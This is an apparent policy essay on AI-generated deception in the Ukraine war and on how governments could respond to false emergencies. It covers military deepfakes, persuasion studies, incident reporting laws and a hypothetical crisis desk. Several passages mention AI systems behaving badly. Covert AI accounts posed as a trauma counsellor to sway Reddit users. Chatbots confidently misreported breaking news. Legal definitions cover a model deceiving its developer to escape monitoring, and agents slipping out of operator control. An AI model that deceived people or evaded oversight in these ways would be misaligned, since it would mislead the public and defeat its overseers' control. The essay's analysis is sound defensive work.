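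The case for using AI to deceive is strongest when the target is military, the lie expires within hours and the deception doesn't abuse protections under the law of war. It is much weaker when an army invents civilians, journalists or mass movements to change opinion over months. Clips cross borders, so voters at home will see them, and a parliament can't easily supervise a campaign that depends on hiding who runs it. Once the campaign is exposed, an adversary can also cite it to dismiss any true accusation. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to disparage Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. Filipinos who read that have a good reason to doubt later American warnings about Chinese disinformation.

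Since 2022 Ukraine has run a programme called I Want to Live, which invites Russian soldiers to arrange their surrender through a hotline and chatbots. A soldier who contacts it risks his life by trusting that the offer is genuine. If Ukrainian units had sent the same soldiers convincing fakes of their own officers, fewer would take that risk. That loss could outweigh the one position a fake order might gain, because a credible offer of surrender can work for the rest of the war.

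American law regulates purpose and audience more than technique. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, Congress affirmed that the Pentagon may conduct clandestine operations in the information environment to defend the country and its allies. Another statute bars it from spending money on propaganda inside the United States unless Congress has authorised it. Neither provision distinguishes AI-generated video from a forged leaflet. In 2025 The Intercept published a document in which US Special Operations Command sought AI agents for influencing foreign audiences, but the document is not evidence that anyone has used them.

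NATO's AI principles, adopted in 2021, require members to use AI lawfully and keep it traceable and under human control, which leaves room for ruses. In a 2026 newsletter from NATO Allied Command Transformation, the alliance's command for developing future forces, Tanna Krewson argues that NATO should influence adversary audiences when its legal and ethical principles allow, and should keep humans in the loop. The article is not official policy. Krewson also thinks that accurate facts alone rarely move people, because they judge information by whether it fits their identity. If that is right, it weakens the case for relying on truthful messages, but equally the case for elaborate fakes, since a true story that fits an audience's identity would have the same effect without the risk of exposure.

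Given these arguments, a reasonable rule would let commanders use synthetic deception against enemy forces for short periods, with a lawyer's approval and a record of who made each file. It would require the army to put its name on any persuasion aimed at civilians. The rule would forbid some operations that might work, and it would not bind the Russian army.

### Automated personas and persuasion

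There is less evidence from the war in Ukraine than warnings suggest of networks of AI personas that hold conversations without a human operator. Much of the fear about AI in information operations concerns these networks. RUSI's *Putin is weaponising AI to target Brits with disinformation campaign* (2025) reports that Russian operations already use automated tools to write articles and social media posts, and gives the Doppelganger campaign as an example. The Forum for Ukrainian Studies describes automated networks that push content on Telegram and time it to events at the front, but gives no measurements. Automated posting is much simpler than running a persona that remembers an argument and adapts to the person it is talking to.

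The best evidence from a Russian operation concerns articles. In *Generative Propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a site linked to Storm-1516 before and after its operators began using OpenAI's models to rewrite news. The site published more and covered more subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI saved the operators effort but did not make their articles noticeably more persuasive.

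In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51 percent and better instructions raised it by up to 27 percent, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. These gains are relative, and the participants had agreed to talk with an AI, whereas a soldier who gets an unexpected message from a stranger can ignore it.

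In April 2025, moderators of a Reddit debating forum disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly tested AI accounts on its users. The accounts had posted over 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. A draft paper reported that the accounts changed users' minds several times as often as people did, but the researchers decided not to publish it after protests. Users of that forum come to have their views challenged, so the figure probably overstates what such accounts could do on a Ukrainian mobilisation channel. It is more worrying that the accounts operated for months among experienced debaters.

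An army that ran personas would also have trouble measuring their effect. The Allied Command Transformation newsletter summarises a study by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, which tested how well language models judge a text's tone and its attitude to countries such as Ukraine. The study used about 1,000 texts each in English, Lithuanian and Russian. The models did worst in Russian, where roughly one classification in three could be wrong. Staff who used such a model to track Russian opinion could mistake its errors for signs that the personas were working. Training the model further on the exact task helped more than giving it better instructions.

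### Orders, authentication and damage reports

Soldiers should not act on an order to surrender, withdraw or cease fire just because they recognise the face or voice giving it. The unit should confirm the order through a separate channel, using a code exchanged in person. Until then, it should follow its last confirmed order. Unlike Ukraine's blanket warning of March 2022, a lasting rule has to let real orders through. This matters most for a unit that is cut off without a radio, so its commander needs authority in advance to surrender or break out on his own judgement.

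Armies could test this in exercises by mixing false orders with real ones and recording when units obey a false order or ignore a real one. Similarly, a message offering surrender should only start the exchange, and the soldiers should then prove their intent by visible acts, such as leaving their weapons behind and following a drone along an agreed route.

Reports of captured ground need at least three labels: claimed, seen and held. A flag video can support "seen" if a staff officer has the whole unedited recording and the drone's flight log. "Held" should require observation over several days by a different unit, because the reporting unit has an interest in the answer. Headquarters can't re-check every claim, but if it sends its own drone to a random one in five claimed captures, a brigade that fakes seven, the number the blogger attributed to the 36th, has a 79 percent chance of being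 caught. That figure holds only if the officers who send the drone are outside the chain of command that wants the good news.

Cameras that sign each file when they record it would help show that a recording is authentic, but not that the claim made about it is true. ComplexDiscovery notes that Leica builds signing into cameras and that Sony and Canon have added it to some models, while Nikon suspended its service in 2025 after a security flaw and revoked the certificates. An enemy who captures such a camera may also be able to sign files with it.

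Damage reports will need the same treatment now that the fakes include artillery strikes. Ukraine awards its drone units points, which they can exchange for equipment, when staff confirm their hits on video. The scheme rewards convincing video, as the Kremlin's deadlines do, so the reviewers should ask for the original recording, check some strikes with another drone or a satellite, and take back the points when a claim turns out to be false. Russian officers appear to have few safe ways to admit a missed deadline, so the reviewers should also make it safe for Ukrainian crews to admit a miss.

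## Building a national response to AI incidents

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require companies to report AI incidents. None of these laws would require anyone to respond to the kinds of fakes Ukraine has faced since 2022, and in most cases nobody would have to report them. The laws cover problems with a developer's own models, and people who fake a president's surrender rarely develop the models they use.

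### What the reporting laws cover

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train the largest models, those that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, these companies must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

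- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and people die or suffer injury as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
- A model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.
- A catastrophic risk comes true.

To count as a catastrophe, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or acted without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

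Suppose a Russian unit downloads an open voice-cloning model, runs it on its own computers and fakes an order from a foreign defence minister, causing a crush at a border crossing that kills 60 people. The death toll is high enough for California's law, but the incident meets few of the law's other conditions. Cloning a voice takes a far smaller model than the law covers, a person chose the words and sent the file, and the unit is not a developer that California can fine. Using a large commercial model to write the script would probably not change this, because a person would still have directed the deception. There might be a case for applying the law if a frontier model had planned and run the whole deception by itself.

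New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions with a shorter deadline, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act covers incidents that include death, serious harm to health and significant disruption of critical infrastructure (2B Advice, *Serious AI incidents*, 2025), so the border deaths would qualify as harm. But the duty to report falls on the providers of high-risk systems, and a general voice-cloning tool isn't normally high-risk. The Act does treat systems intended to sway voters as high-risk, but if a hostile state built one, the duty to report would fall on that state.

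| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Does the cloned minister count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Without delay | Almost certainly not |

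An amendment to the AI Act also postponed most duties on stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Act's requirement that companies mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way may help more. Systems already on the market in August have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Like a watermark, the mark identifies only fakes made with a compliant product.

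Two bills in the US Congress also focus on developers. The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require reports to the Commerce Secretary. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a second bill that would let regulators slow a model down, limit access to it or shut it off, depending on the severity of the threat.

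Legislators deliberately wrote these laws for accidents and misuse that only a developer can see. A state doesn't need a company to tell it that a fake recording of its own minister is spreading online. Requiring voice-cloning firms to report every fake would flood regulators with reports of frauds and jokes, while hostile states carried on using open models. Countries lack somebody with a duty to act. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* makes the same complaint about AI emergencies in general, stating that "reporting is not response".

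### What the databases do

Incident databases cover fakes. The OECD's monitor has entries on the impersonation of Kyiv's mayor and the invented Polish soldiers, although the first repeats a doubtful claim about deepfake technology and the second overstates the evidence about Russia. Software writes the summaries and the reasons for including each event. OECD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises* (2025) classifies criminals' growing use of AI as an incident, though it is a trend. OECD's *Advocacy Group Urges US to Screen AI Models for Security Risks* (2026) concerns a lobbying request. A government can therefore learn little about how often incidents happen by counting the entries.

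California's register will have the opposite faults. Its reports will come from companies that know the facts, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals once a year. Members of the public may also report incidents, such as an AI impersonation of a minister, and the office may review these reports, but the law does not require it to reply.

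Researchers can use both kinds of record to find patterns after the event. Neither alerts a broadcaster or a barracks.

### Treating an information crisis like a flood

The most developed alternative is *Emergency Management and Information Integrity* (Adam, Lai and colleagues, 2023), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. It proposes that governments plan for information crises in four phases, as they do for floods and earthquakes.

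**Prevention and mitigation** reduce risk beforehand, for example through media literacy and support for independent news. **Preparedness** makes a response possible through training, exercises and information-sharing agreements. **Response** means the interventions themselves. **Recovery** repairs the damage, which in Ukraine includes helping news outlets that have lost income and gathering evidence for war crimes cases.

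The proposal came out of an attempt to help Ukraine. Carnegie ran Info Integrity Ukraine, a network that connected 54 government agencies, technology companies and civil society organisations, with Canadian funding and NATO StratCom COE as a partner. Over 11 months, the team carried out 57 assessments of members' needs. It also collected the measures publicly announced by four technology companies and by the G7 countries and observers that work together on foreign threats to democracy.

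The most common complaint was too little coordination. Members duplicated one another's work and didn't know whom to ask for help. Across 74 government measures, an average of seven types of department or agency per country worked on the information environment in Ukraine, often without knowing what the others were doing. Governments and companies put most of their effort into response and little into recovery, and very few company measures dealt with preparedness.

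The project also showed why recovery needs planning from the first day. It helped people who wanted to prosecute Russia for war propaganda, and they needed posts that platforms might already have deleted for breaking the rules. Removing a clip quickly protects viewers, but it also destroys evidence unless someone keeps a copy.

Adam and colleagues conclude that a formal plan would have prevented many of the problems. They have no comparison to support this, since no similar network worked with such a plan. Their data probably also exaggerate the neglect of preparation, because companies announce account removals but rarely announce exercises. They partly acknowledge this second problem. They also point out that Ukraine began the full-scale war with programmes already running and a well-trained civil society, which other countries may not have.

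The comparison with natural disasters is limited because governments planning for an information crisis must decide which statements count as the hazard, and some of the people making them will be citizens expressing political views. Adam and colleagues want national governments to give a "homogenous, coordinated response", which fits poorly with Ukraine's overlapping groups of fact-checkers. The RAND approach, which coordinates ministries and leaves fact-checkers alone, would keep most of the benefit.

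### Fifteen crises and three wrong answers from Grok

Ukraine's experience comes from a war, whereas *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, a study from the Alan Turing Institute in London, looked at AI fakes and chatbots in shorter emergencies, several of them in countries at peace. According to *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026), the team reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts and simulated a security incident. They found 15 international crises since July 2024 in which AI-related information threats played a part.

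Some of the most instructive mistakes came from chatbots, which dismissed genuine material and accepted false material. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* reports that X's chatbot Grok called a genuine London police video of a protest fake, and the false claim drew two million views. Grok also accepted as authentic a deepfake image, shared by the Pravda network, that appeared to show a survivor of the December 2025 Bondi Beach terrorist attack faking his injuries. During the India–Pakistan fighting of 2025, Grok misidentified old footage of a Sudanese airport as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase.

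Sam Stockwell explains that chatbots rely on web searches for events too recent for their training data, so they repeat whatever people have posted. Stockwell (2026) adds in *Riot Starter* that chatbots answer even when they lack the information, instead of saying so. The study recommends showing a pop-up warning while an event is unfolding. The warning would be cheap but may not achieve much, since many viewers overlooked a visible Sora watermark.

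These are notable errors, and nobody has measured how often chatbots get breaking news right. The 15 crises have a similar limitation because the researchers chose them for AI's role, so the list can't show how often crises pass without AI or what AI added. After the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024, people made violent AI songs and images, but a false story about the suspect set off the riots. AI's part in that story was helping the website Channel3Now produce news cheaply. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the lack of facts about the suspect, which left room for rumours.

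Stockwell and colleagues want the British government to write an AI-specific crisis response plan. It would contain indicators to monitor, severity thresholds for escalating a case, and agreed ways to share data with AI companies. They also want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, to set up channels for passing on threat intelligence.

Their own evidence casts doubt on limiting that plan to AI incidents. Stockwell told a Polish news agency that only about 4 to 5 percent of the disinformation in the 2024 European elections came from AI tools, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. A team that handled only AI fakes would have missed about 95 percent of it. The team would also have to prove that a recording was made with AI before starting work, which can take longer than the crisis lasts.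 It should instead decide when to respond based on what a false message could make people do, regardless of how the message was made.

### Emergency powers

In September 2025, a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that the UK lacked the powers it would need in an AI emergency. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that officials might pull levers and find "they're not really attached to anything". The report's 34 proposals include regular exercises and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. According to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the proposed powers would let the government demand information from AI companies, direct what they do, and restrict access to a model during a crisis.

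Against wartime fakes, the power to demand information from AI companies is more useful than the power to restrict access to their models. A company whose model generated a false recording may be able to find it in its logs and identify the account that requested it, but getting this information through a court order might take weeks. By the time access is restricted, the recording is already circulating, and its maker can switch to another tool. Neither power helps if the recording was made with an open model on a Russian computer.

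Emergency measures can go further than the evidence supports, as a 2026 case in the United States shows. The government imposed controls on Anthropic because of a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* reports that Anthropic's tests had shown that less capable models could produce the same results, and that more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated. The Commerce Secretary withdrew the controls almost 20 days later, after the company promised closer cooperation. A law that grants such powers should make them expire within days unless a court or parliament renews them.

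### A design for the response desk

A national desk for false emergencies could be small. Ukraine's CCD has about 50 staff in wartime, and most of the work described below is telephone calls. The design draws on the three proposals and on what went wrong in Ukraine.

A duty officer is on shift day and night and may publish a first statement without a minister's approval. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, describes UK responsibility for elections, online safety, platforms and crisis communication as split among institutions with overlapping or unclear mandates. A single telephone number would fix much of this problem without merging the institutions.

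The officer uses **severity levels** to decide how to respond. Adam and colleagues and the Turing researchers both call for such a scale, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) already has one for cyberattacks. Of 429 incidents in its 2025 review, 204 fell into the top three categories, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office. If nearly half of all rumours ranked that high, officials would have to appear on television too often, so the scale below ranks rumours by what people would do if they believed them, regardless of view counts.

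| Level | If people believe it, they may | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change an opinion | An invented soldier complains about his officers | Log it and leave it to fact-checkers |
| 2 | Lose money or stay away from a service | A false notice that hospitals are closed | Tell the agency concerned, which answers |
| 3 | Endanger themselves or others within a day | A false evacuation route | Public statement within 30 minutes |
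| 4 | Do so across the country, or alarm another state | A false mobilisation or a false report of attack | All channels, and calls to allies |

A video that only changes opinions stays at level 1, even with ten million views. The state will therefore leave some harmful propaganda unanswered, which is the right tradeoff in peacetime.

**A threshold for speaking** settles how sure the officer has to be. Let *p* be the probability that the message is false, *H* the harm done if a false message goes unanswered for another hour, and *C* the harm done by denying a real one. Speaking is better when

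*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* / (1 − *p*) > *C* / *H*.

If wrongly denying a real mobilisation would be 20 times as harmful as an hour's silence, the officer needs to be more than 95 percent sure that the order is fake before denying it. An alarm from a detector that is right 27 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, is not enough, but a call to the minister is. A weaker statement, such as "we are checking, and any real order will appear here", does little harm if the order turns out to be genuine. If that harm is a quarter of the harm from an hour's silence, being 20 percent sure is enough. Air-raid warnings are the exception. People who wait for confirmation may die, so the officer should tell them to take shelter first.

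Agreeing on contacts before an incident saves the first hour of the response. New York's RAISE Act requires each large developer to give the state a first, second and third contact person, and other governments could copy this. But those contacts handle questions about the Act, which doesn't cover small voice-cloning firms, so an incident desk would need its own list that also includes platforms, mobile operators and chatbot companies. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, argues that organisations can activate protocols agreed in advance without waiting for governments to reach a consensus.

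**Authenticated channels** let people check whether an order is genuine. The government could announce, before a crisis, that a mobilisation order is valid only if it appears both in the official gazette and on the public broadcaster. Ukraine's foreign ministry similarly puts a QR code on its synthetic spokesperson's videos so that viewers can verify them. Requiring two channels is safer than relying on one because either could be hacked, as Ukrainian news sites and a television ticker were. Announcing the rule is also a form of prebunking. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025) suggests warning people about fabricated official warnings before periods when they are likely, such as hurricane season or elections.

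Exercises replace the daily practice that Ukraine's staff get. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes how Demos, a British think tank, and Turing Institute researchers mapped what citizens, governments, platforms and hostile actors would each do in a set of imagined crises. A useful exercise would also include a genuine recording that embarrasses the government, to see whether anyone calls it fake. Every case above level 2 is reviewed afterwards, and an outside auditor publishes the response time, the mistakes and every request to a company.

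### Forty-eight hours

Suppose a European country at peace is three weeks from an election. At 18:40 on a Friday, a 40-second recording starts to spread through private messaging groups. In it, a voice that sounds exactly like the defence minister's orders all men between 18 and 45 to report to the nearest barracks by six the next morning.

Twelve minutes later, a local radio station calls the desk to ask whether it should broadcast the recording. The duty officer opens a log and sets the level at 4. She can't see how far the recording has spread because the groups are private, but the level doesn't depend on that. She doesn't yet need a detector to find out whether the minister gave the order. She telephones the minister, who gives a code word they exchanged in person and says no. The gazette contains no such order.

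At 19:10 she publishes the first statement. It says that as of 19:10 there is no mobilisation, that a real order would appear in the gazette and on the public broadcaster, and that the next update will come at 20:00. It does not mention AI or Russia, because she does not know whether either was involved.

In the next half hour the desk sends the same text to barracks, police, border guards and mayors, who will meet people who believed the recording. The foreign ministry calls neighbouring governments, because a country that thinks its neighbour is mobilising may raise its own alert level, and that could do more damage than the fake.

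By hour 2 the platforms have the recording, though they can't delete it from encrypted chats. Two AI companies reply that their systems didn't generate it, and a third can't answer before Monday. A colleague asks five chatbots whether the country has mobilised. One answers yes and cites two websites that copied the rumour, so the desk calls its contact at the company that runs the chatbot.

In hour 4, a second and more damaging recording appears. It is real, and in it the minister discusses call-up plans at a closed meeting in the spring. An adviser proposes calling it another fake, which half the country would believe that evening. The officer refuses to publish that, and the minister confirms the recording, gives the date and explains that every defence ministry plans for mobilisation. If the minister had denied it, anyone at the meeting could have exposed the lie and destroyed the credibility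 of the 19:10 statement too.

At hour 12, on Saturday morning, about 300 men are standing outside barracks. Most went to bed before the denial, and nobody had published it in the minority language that some of them speak. The desk translates it, and local radio repeats it until people stop arriving. That afternoon, the level drops to 2.

By hour 24 analysts are confident that the first voice is synthetic. The desk publishes that finding and says it does not know which tool made the recording, who posted it first, or who was behind it. The governing party would like to blame Russia, and the opposition suspects that the government staged the affair to look strong before the vote. The desk gives both the same briefing at the same time. At hour 30 police find the earliest known uploader, a student in the capital who says a stranger paid for the post. Because this is now a criminal inquiry, the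 desk gives police its copies of the files and does not comment on the student.

The officer closes the case at hour 48. The published timeline will show that the first answer came after 30 minutes and that the response failed to reach minority-language speakers for 12 hours. It will also list the requests made to companies and their replies. No AI incident law has required anyone to file a report during those two days.

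### What carries over to a country at peace

The telephone calls, the code word and the timed statement would work in any country with a functioning ministry. Other parts of Ukraine's approach depended on wartime conditions.

Ukraine has a known enemy, so a Ukrainian analyst who guesses that Russia is behind a fake surrender will usually be right. By contrast, the rumour that spread after a car drove into the crowd at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025 had no apparent link to a foreign state. Inauthentic accounts, apparently seeking advertising revenue, produced 40 percent of the speculation that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker. Stockwell rightly treats this as a sign of how much bots matter. But the other 60 percent came from accounts that appeared to belong to real people, so closing every fake account would have left most of the rumour in place.

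Many Ukrainians also wanted to believe the denial. In peacetime, much of the public may have voted against the minister who issues a denial, and some of them will trust a fact-checker, a mayor or a bishop more. This is a reason to have independent checkers ready to confirm the desk's statement from their own evidence, and not to copy Ukraine's joint news broadcast.

Elections raise the hardest questions because the governing party is competing in them. CETaS, the Turing Institute centre behind the crisis study, found that some political parties had made the misuse of AI in 2025 elections worse. If a fake shows an opposition candidate taking a bribe, a government desk may look helpful if it debunks the fake, but it will look partisan if it hesitates. The desk should leave candidates to respond to fakes about themselves and limit itself to facts about the vote, such as the date and the location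 of polling stations. It would be better for an independent electoral commission to provide even those facts.

Peacetime officials also have legal reasons to stay silent. Courts may restrict what police can say about a suspect before trial, which can leave the kind of gap that rumours filled after Southport. Crest Advisory, a British crime and policing consultancy, describes false images of the victim that circulated after a stabbing in Belfast in June 2026, and the spread of content that observers linked to disorder in the city. It warns that planners may underestimate how much false information can worsen an existing crisis. In such cases the useful reform may be a rule on which facts police can release within an hour, rather than more deepfake expertise.

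Ukraine's measures under martial law are the hardest for other countries to adopt. Its bans on channels, limits on reporters and security service list of hostile Telegram accounts rest on powers that a court in a peaceful democracy would probably strike down, so an incident response desk that needs them to function is badly designed.

### The censor objection

Critics argue that a government office that decides what is false will eventually label its opponents' claims false. Ukrainian journalists said this about the disinformation law proposed in 2020, and American conservatives said it about the Global Engagement Center. Neither group's argument depends on bad intentions. Adam and colleagues themselves observe that the urge to act in a crisis encourages excessive enforcement. An office with staff and a budget also has an incentive to find more crises.

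Some of the proposals would justify the critics' concerns. Adam and colleagues suggest that governments work with civil society and international organisations to draw up lists of trusted information sources for technology companies, while taking media pluralism into account. This is close to the rating of news outlets that brought the American centre into court. Stockwell argues that defamatory deepfakes of election candidates go beyond free expression and that regulators need a way to get them removed quickly. This is reasonable for a fake that endangers a candidate, but the target of a satirical video may also consider it defamatory.

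The safeguards that Adam and colleagues offer concern openness. They want governments to explain how they decide when security conflicts with transparency, to report publicly on how they coordinated, and to hire independent auditors. These measures would expose abuse after it had happened. Limits on what the desk can do would prevent more of it:

- It speaks only about the state's own acts and about immediate danger, and never about opinions or the reliability of a news outlet.
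- It has no power to order a removal. It can report a post under a platform's rules, as anyone can, and it publishes each report within a month.
- A career official runs it for a fixed term, and ministers cannot dismiss that person for a statement they dislike.
- Its mandate lapses after a few years unless parliament renews it, and the opposition chooses the auditor.

A platform may still treat a request from the state as an order, and publication a month later won't help someone whose post vanished the day before an election. The desk could reduce this risk by reporting only copies of a fake official message, not posts by identifiable citizens. The limits also don't stop the desk itself from lying. A government that was planning a mobilisation could use the trusted channel to deny it. The only protection is for the channel to have such a good record that a lie would destroy trust in it,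 and for officials to know this.

### Other AI incidents

In October 2026 the British government began planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, work announced in a ministerial statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). The statement mentions deepfakes as a tool of fraud, but the plan covers agents. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major agent incident could unfold faster and more widely than the incidents governments usually handle. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a Chinese guide to emergency response for generative AI services, issued in September 2025.

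A country could build one desk for fakes, AI-run cyberattacks and agents that escape control, but the overlap is only partial.

| Function | False mobilisation order | AI-run cyberattack | Agent beyond its operator's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty officer, log and severity levels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contacts at AI developers | Sometimes, if a company's tool made it | Yes, to close accounts | Essential |
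| Authenticated public channels | Essential | Yes, for instructions to users | Yes |
| Checking recordings, tracking rumours | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Cutting off servers or restricting a model | Little use | Useful unless the model is open | The main remedy |
| Speaking within minutes | Yes | Often unwise | Depends on the danger |

A shared team would most easily go wrong on the last row. Cyber teams learn to keep quiet about a software flaw until engineers have repaired it, because announcing it earlier invites other attackers to use it. But a false order loses its force once the public knows it is false, so the same silence would have left 300 men outside the barracks and many more on the road.

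Reporting laws fit these other incidents much better. California's law lists cyberattacks that a frontier model carries out without meaningful oversight, if the damage is great enough. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) goes further. It would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of any event that weakened their case that a model is safe for national security, and the agency could then coordinate containment. That works because the developer is likely to notice such an event first, whereas a radio station or a frightened family is the first to notice an AI clone of a minister.

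Preventing AI loss of control also differs from preventing deception. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments help protect model weights from theft and that developers build stronger safety cultures. These measures may keep a dangerous agent from escaping human control, but they come too late for voice cloning because anyone can already download the models. To reduce the number of people who obey a false order, a government has to prepare the people who will hear it and strengthen the channels they check.
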